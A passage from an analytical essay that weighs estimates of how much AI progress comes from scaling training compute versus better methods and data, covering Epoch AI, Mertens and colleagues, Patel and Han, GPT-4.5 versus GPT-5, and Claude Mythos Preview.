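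These results are useful as history, but they cover only pretraining and stop in 2023. Ho and colleagues also warn that scaling and better methods arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and that the data do not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more serious problem: developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. A developer with excellent methods may choose a smaller run because it can already beat its rivals. Compute and data will then look less effective than they are, and the regression will overstate progress in methods. Ho and colleagues' fit gave a data exponent of about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. If selection explained the whole gap, their estimated rate of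 progress would be about nine times too high, and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to about 13%.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Selection can also bias the estimate in the other direction if the developers with the best methods also use the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when better methods went with smaller datasets and 16.5% when they went with larger ones.

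More recent estimates of efficiency growth are mostly higher. The table shows what they would imply for scaling if training compute grew fourfold a year, roughly its historical rate among notable models. The first three ranges are 95% intervals and the last is an 80% interval.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Scaling's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 56% (25% to 77%) |
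| Epoch AI, common capability scale, main method | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 44% (26% to 67%) |
| Epoch AI, common capability scale, simple regression | 20-fold (7 to 40) | 32% (27% to 42%) |
| Epoch AI, overall guess including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 38% (26% to 67%) |

Estimates of algorithmic progress that measure different things have no particular reason to match, though some analysts find it reassuring when estimates agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year: Ho and colleagues' figure, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the result of *The Price of Progress*. Ho and colleagues measured pretraining loss, while *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running finished models.

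The simplest method, comparing how much training compute older and newer models used to reach the same capability, can give absurd results when there are few models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

The fourfold growth in compute is also uncertain, because the models that use the most compute are not always the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), compute for the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, but most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is at most 1.6-fold growth a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, scaling's share of progress would be 41% with fivefold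 growth in compute and no more than 16% with 1.6-fold growth.

### The case that compute explains 80–90%

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reach the strongest conclusion in favor of scaling. They assembled 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

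The score comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The period effect is progress that all developers share, the developer effect is a company's own techniques (the "secret sauce"), and the model effect is whatever remains. Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The period effect rose by 0.69 from the first period to the last, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

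Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 80% to 90% among the best models. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%). The regression attributes +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developer, and −1.3 to GPT-4.5 being unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model.

This result depends on an estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on size and data figures from Alan D. Thompson's website LifeArchitect.ai. Other outside estimates are about a tenth as large. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests 3 × 10²⁶, and a comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶. If the true figure is 3 × 10²⁶ and the slope stays the same, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.0, and most of GPT-4.5's supposed inefficiency disappears.

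The slope is also uncertain. In the larger half of the major developers' models, it is 0.47 instead of 0.79. Using the lower slope would reduce compute's contribution again, to 1.2, about half of the total gain. Errors in the compute figures and diminishing returns to scale would both flatten the slope like this.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates and still found scaling to be the largest cause. In this version the best model is DeepSeek V3, and compute contributes 1.5. But they use 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for V3, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would produce almost exactly this gap. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute contributes 0.5 out of a total gain of 1.8, or 27%. (Their table gives the total as 2.5, but V3's score of 73.2% implies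 1.8.) Correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the slope, so 27% isn't a replacement estimate, but it does show that the check fails to confirm the main result.

The main analysis also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on their inference compute. When they are added, frontier progress appears less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. The 80–90% estimate therefore applies to non-reasoning models up to early 2025 and is weak evidence about later progress, much of which has come from reinforcement learning.

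### Experiments on small models

Researchers who train their own models can set the compute, which removes both the estimation errors and the selection problem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe (including the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule) and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would have favored whichever collection most resembled it.

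At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes to using 3.7 times as much. The two hardly interacted, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they were equivalent to about 44 times as much compute over six years, or a factor of 1.9 per year, and data accounts for about two-thirds of that gain on a log scale.

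This is good evidence about small models, but frontier models use millions of times more compute. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for frontier models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb lower-quality material, and strict filtering would force its developer to repeat the same text many times. They also think the experiment understates the value of recipes, because much of the research on them went into making large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. Those problems are rare in models trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

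Better data can also make scaling possible. The 2019 OpenWebText dataset contains about 9 billion tokens, so a training run as long as Llama 3.1 405B's would have had to repeat it about 1,700 times. Part of the gain from a large training budget therefore depends on having collected enough text.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues ran similar experiments on individual changes to model design and training, such as new activation functions and optimizers. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped. At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, together had the same effect as using 7.9 times as much compute, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

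Gains of this size can't account for the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues inferred. Gundlach and colleagues found most of the difference in two changes whose benefit grows with compute. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and dividing compute better between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, gave a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else contributed a further factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the LSTM's slope would change the total a lot.

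If they are right, a developer can appear to improve its methods steadily without inventing anything. For example, if a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. Yet the same models stay about twice as efficient as dense transformers throughout, which shows no growth.

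When the gain from new methods depends on scale, there is also no single right way to divide progress between scaling and methods, even for someone who knows every number. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented figures. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and new methods to reach a level that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods. Effective compute has grown tenfold, with a factor of 3 from compute and the remaining factor of about 3.3 from the methods.

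But at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods would have performed only as well as the old methods did with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company had changed its methods first and then scaled up, the methods would have contributed a factor of 2.5 and the scaling a factor of 4. Scaling's share is 48% by the first calculation and 60% by the second. The difference comes from using the new methods and more compute together, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

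The ambiguity is small if compute hardly changes between measurements. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their efficiency every few months, so the ambiguity would be small for them. It can be larger in studies that compare models a decade apart. A company could remove most of the doubt by publishing how its new methods perform at last year's scale.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

With GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI tried to repeat its earlier successes by scaling up pretraining. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one was large enough.

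*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, against their pretraining compute, and extended the trend to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. But it could also draw on almost two years of improvements in methods. If those had tripled efficiency each year, its effective compute would have been close to 90 times GPT-4's, and it should have easily beaten the prediction for a tenfold increase. Either GPT-4.5 gained little from newer methods, or the return on compute at its scale was lower than the Llama models suggest.

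Smaller models soon overtook GPT-4.5. Josh You told Transformer that he thinks OpenAI considered the model a big disaster because it seemed worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. By August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on many tasks.

Epoch AI attributes this to the returns to post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken time, experiments and training data that it didn't have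 while rivals were gaining on it. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to test this.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 is unusually informative because it depends only on whether training compute rose or fell, not on precise estimates of either model's compute. If compute fell and performance rose, better methods explain more than the whole gain. This inference covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and some of it paid for the experiments that produced the new methods. GPT-4.5 may also have generated training data for later models, in which case its large pretraining run contributed to them indirectly.

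GPT-4.5 scored well above GPT-4o, so the case doesn't show that pretraining had stopped improving models. OpenAI had found something cheaper to scale, and a developer with a limited budget will choose whichever method improves its models more per dollar, even if both still work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to point the other way. Its *System Card* (2026), dated April 7, describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model scored roughly 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic estimated that its ECI trend had become between 1.9 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the faster period begins. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* adds that the size of the speedup depends on the choice of benchmarks, because the older ones were nearly saturated and few data points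 remained.

Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI models. This does not rule out scaling as a cause, because a decision by its researchers to train a larger model could also count as human research. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but published none of it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that larger or better pretraining was a substantial cause. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he first guessed from Anthropic's overall compute supply that Mythos had used about 10²⁷ FLOP. He later lowered this to about 5 × 10²⁶. Amazon's Rainier data center could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations a month at full speed. If Anthropic used a third of it for three months at 30% utilization, the total is

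1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × ⅓ × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A commenter assumed 40% utilization and a somewhat larger share of Anthropic's chips, and got 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Neither estimate was based on direct evidence about the run, and both would be about half as large if Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

Combined with Nesov's original and revised estimates for the Opus 4.x models, these guesses imply that Mythos used about 2 to 9 times as much compute as those models. At the rates measured for the Llama 3.1 family, that increase would add between 1 and 10 ECI points. Scaling could therefore explain anything from a small part of the 8-point gain to all of it.

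Anthropic's next models also suggest that Mythos Preview's leap didn't come from a new post-training method. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 points above the trend of about 13.6 points a year that Anthropic's models had followed before Mythos. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 hadn't advanced the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Anthropic could probably have applied a new post-training method to the Opus models too, at least by May.

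The leap more likely came from the base model. *Excerpts and notes* describes it as new and big, and reports that Mythos did much better on tests of memorized facts, which usually favor larger models. But a better pretraining recipe or better data would also have helped Mythos without helping an Opus model built on an older base. Mythos is good evidence that improving pretraining still makes models more capable, but we can infer little from it about how much of the leap came from scale.

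### Families trained on one recipe

Comparisons within one family of models still come closest to isolating the effect of scale. Hoffmann and colleagues made the cleanest such comparison, using 400 training runs, but they measured loss in small models. The best public evidence on capability in large models comes from open-weight families such as Llama 3.1.

Even within these families, models differ in more than compute. All three Llama 3.1 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the smallest is heavily over-trained and scores lower than a larger model trained with the same compute could have. This exaggerates the return to compute. Meta also used the largest model to improve the smaller ones, which has the opposite effect, and no one outside Meta can tell which effect is larger.

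An analyst who applies the results to a closed developer has to assume that its return to compute is similar. Ruan and colleagues found that the return differs between model families. Within Llama 3.1, it fell from 10.8 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute at the first step up in size to 4.5 at the second. Suppose a closed developer's new model uses ten times the compute of its predecessor and scores 14 points higher. Scaling would explain 77% of the gain at the first rate and 32% at the second. The lower rate may be the better guess because it comes from larger models, but the largest closed models have probably used more than ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 also predates reasoning models, and reinforcement learning may give a larger boost to a stronger base model.

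Closed developers also train model families. The four Claude models in Anthropic's misalignment audit, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, differ in size and went through post-training together. If Anthropic published only the ratios of their training compute, outsiders could estimate the return to scale for a current frontier training recipe without learning how much compute any model used. Outsiders would also need to know whether the four models share the same pretraining data and whether the larger ones helped train the smaller ones.
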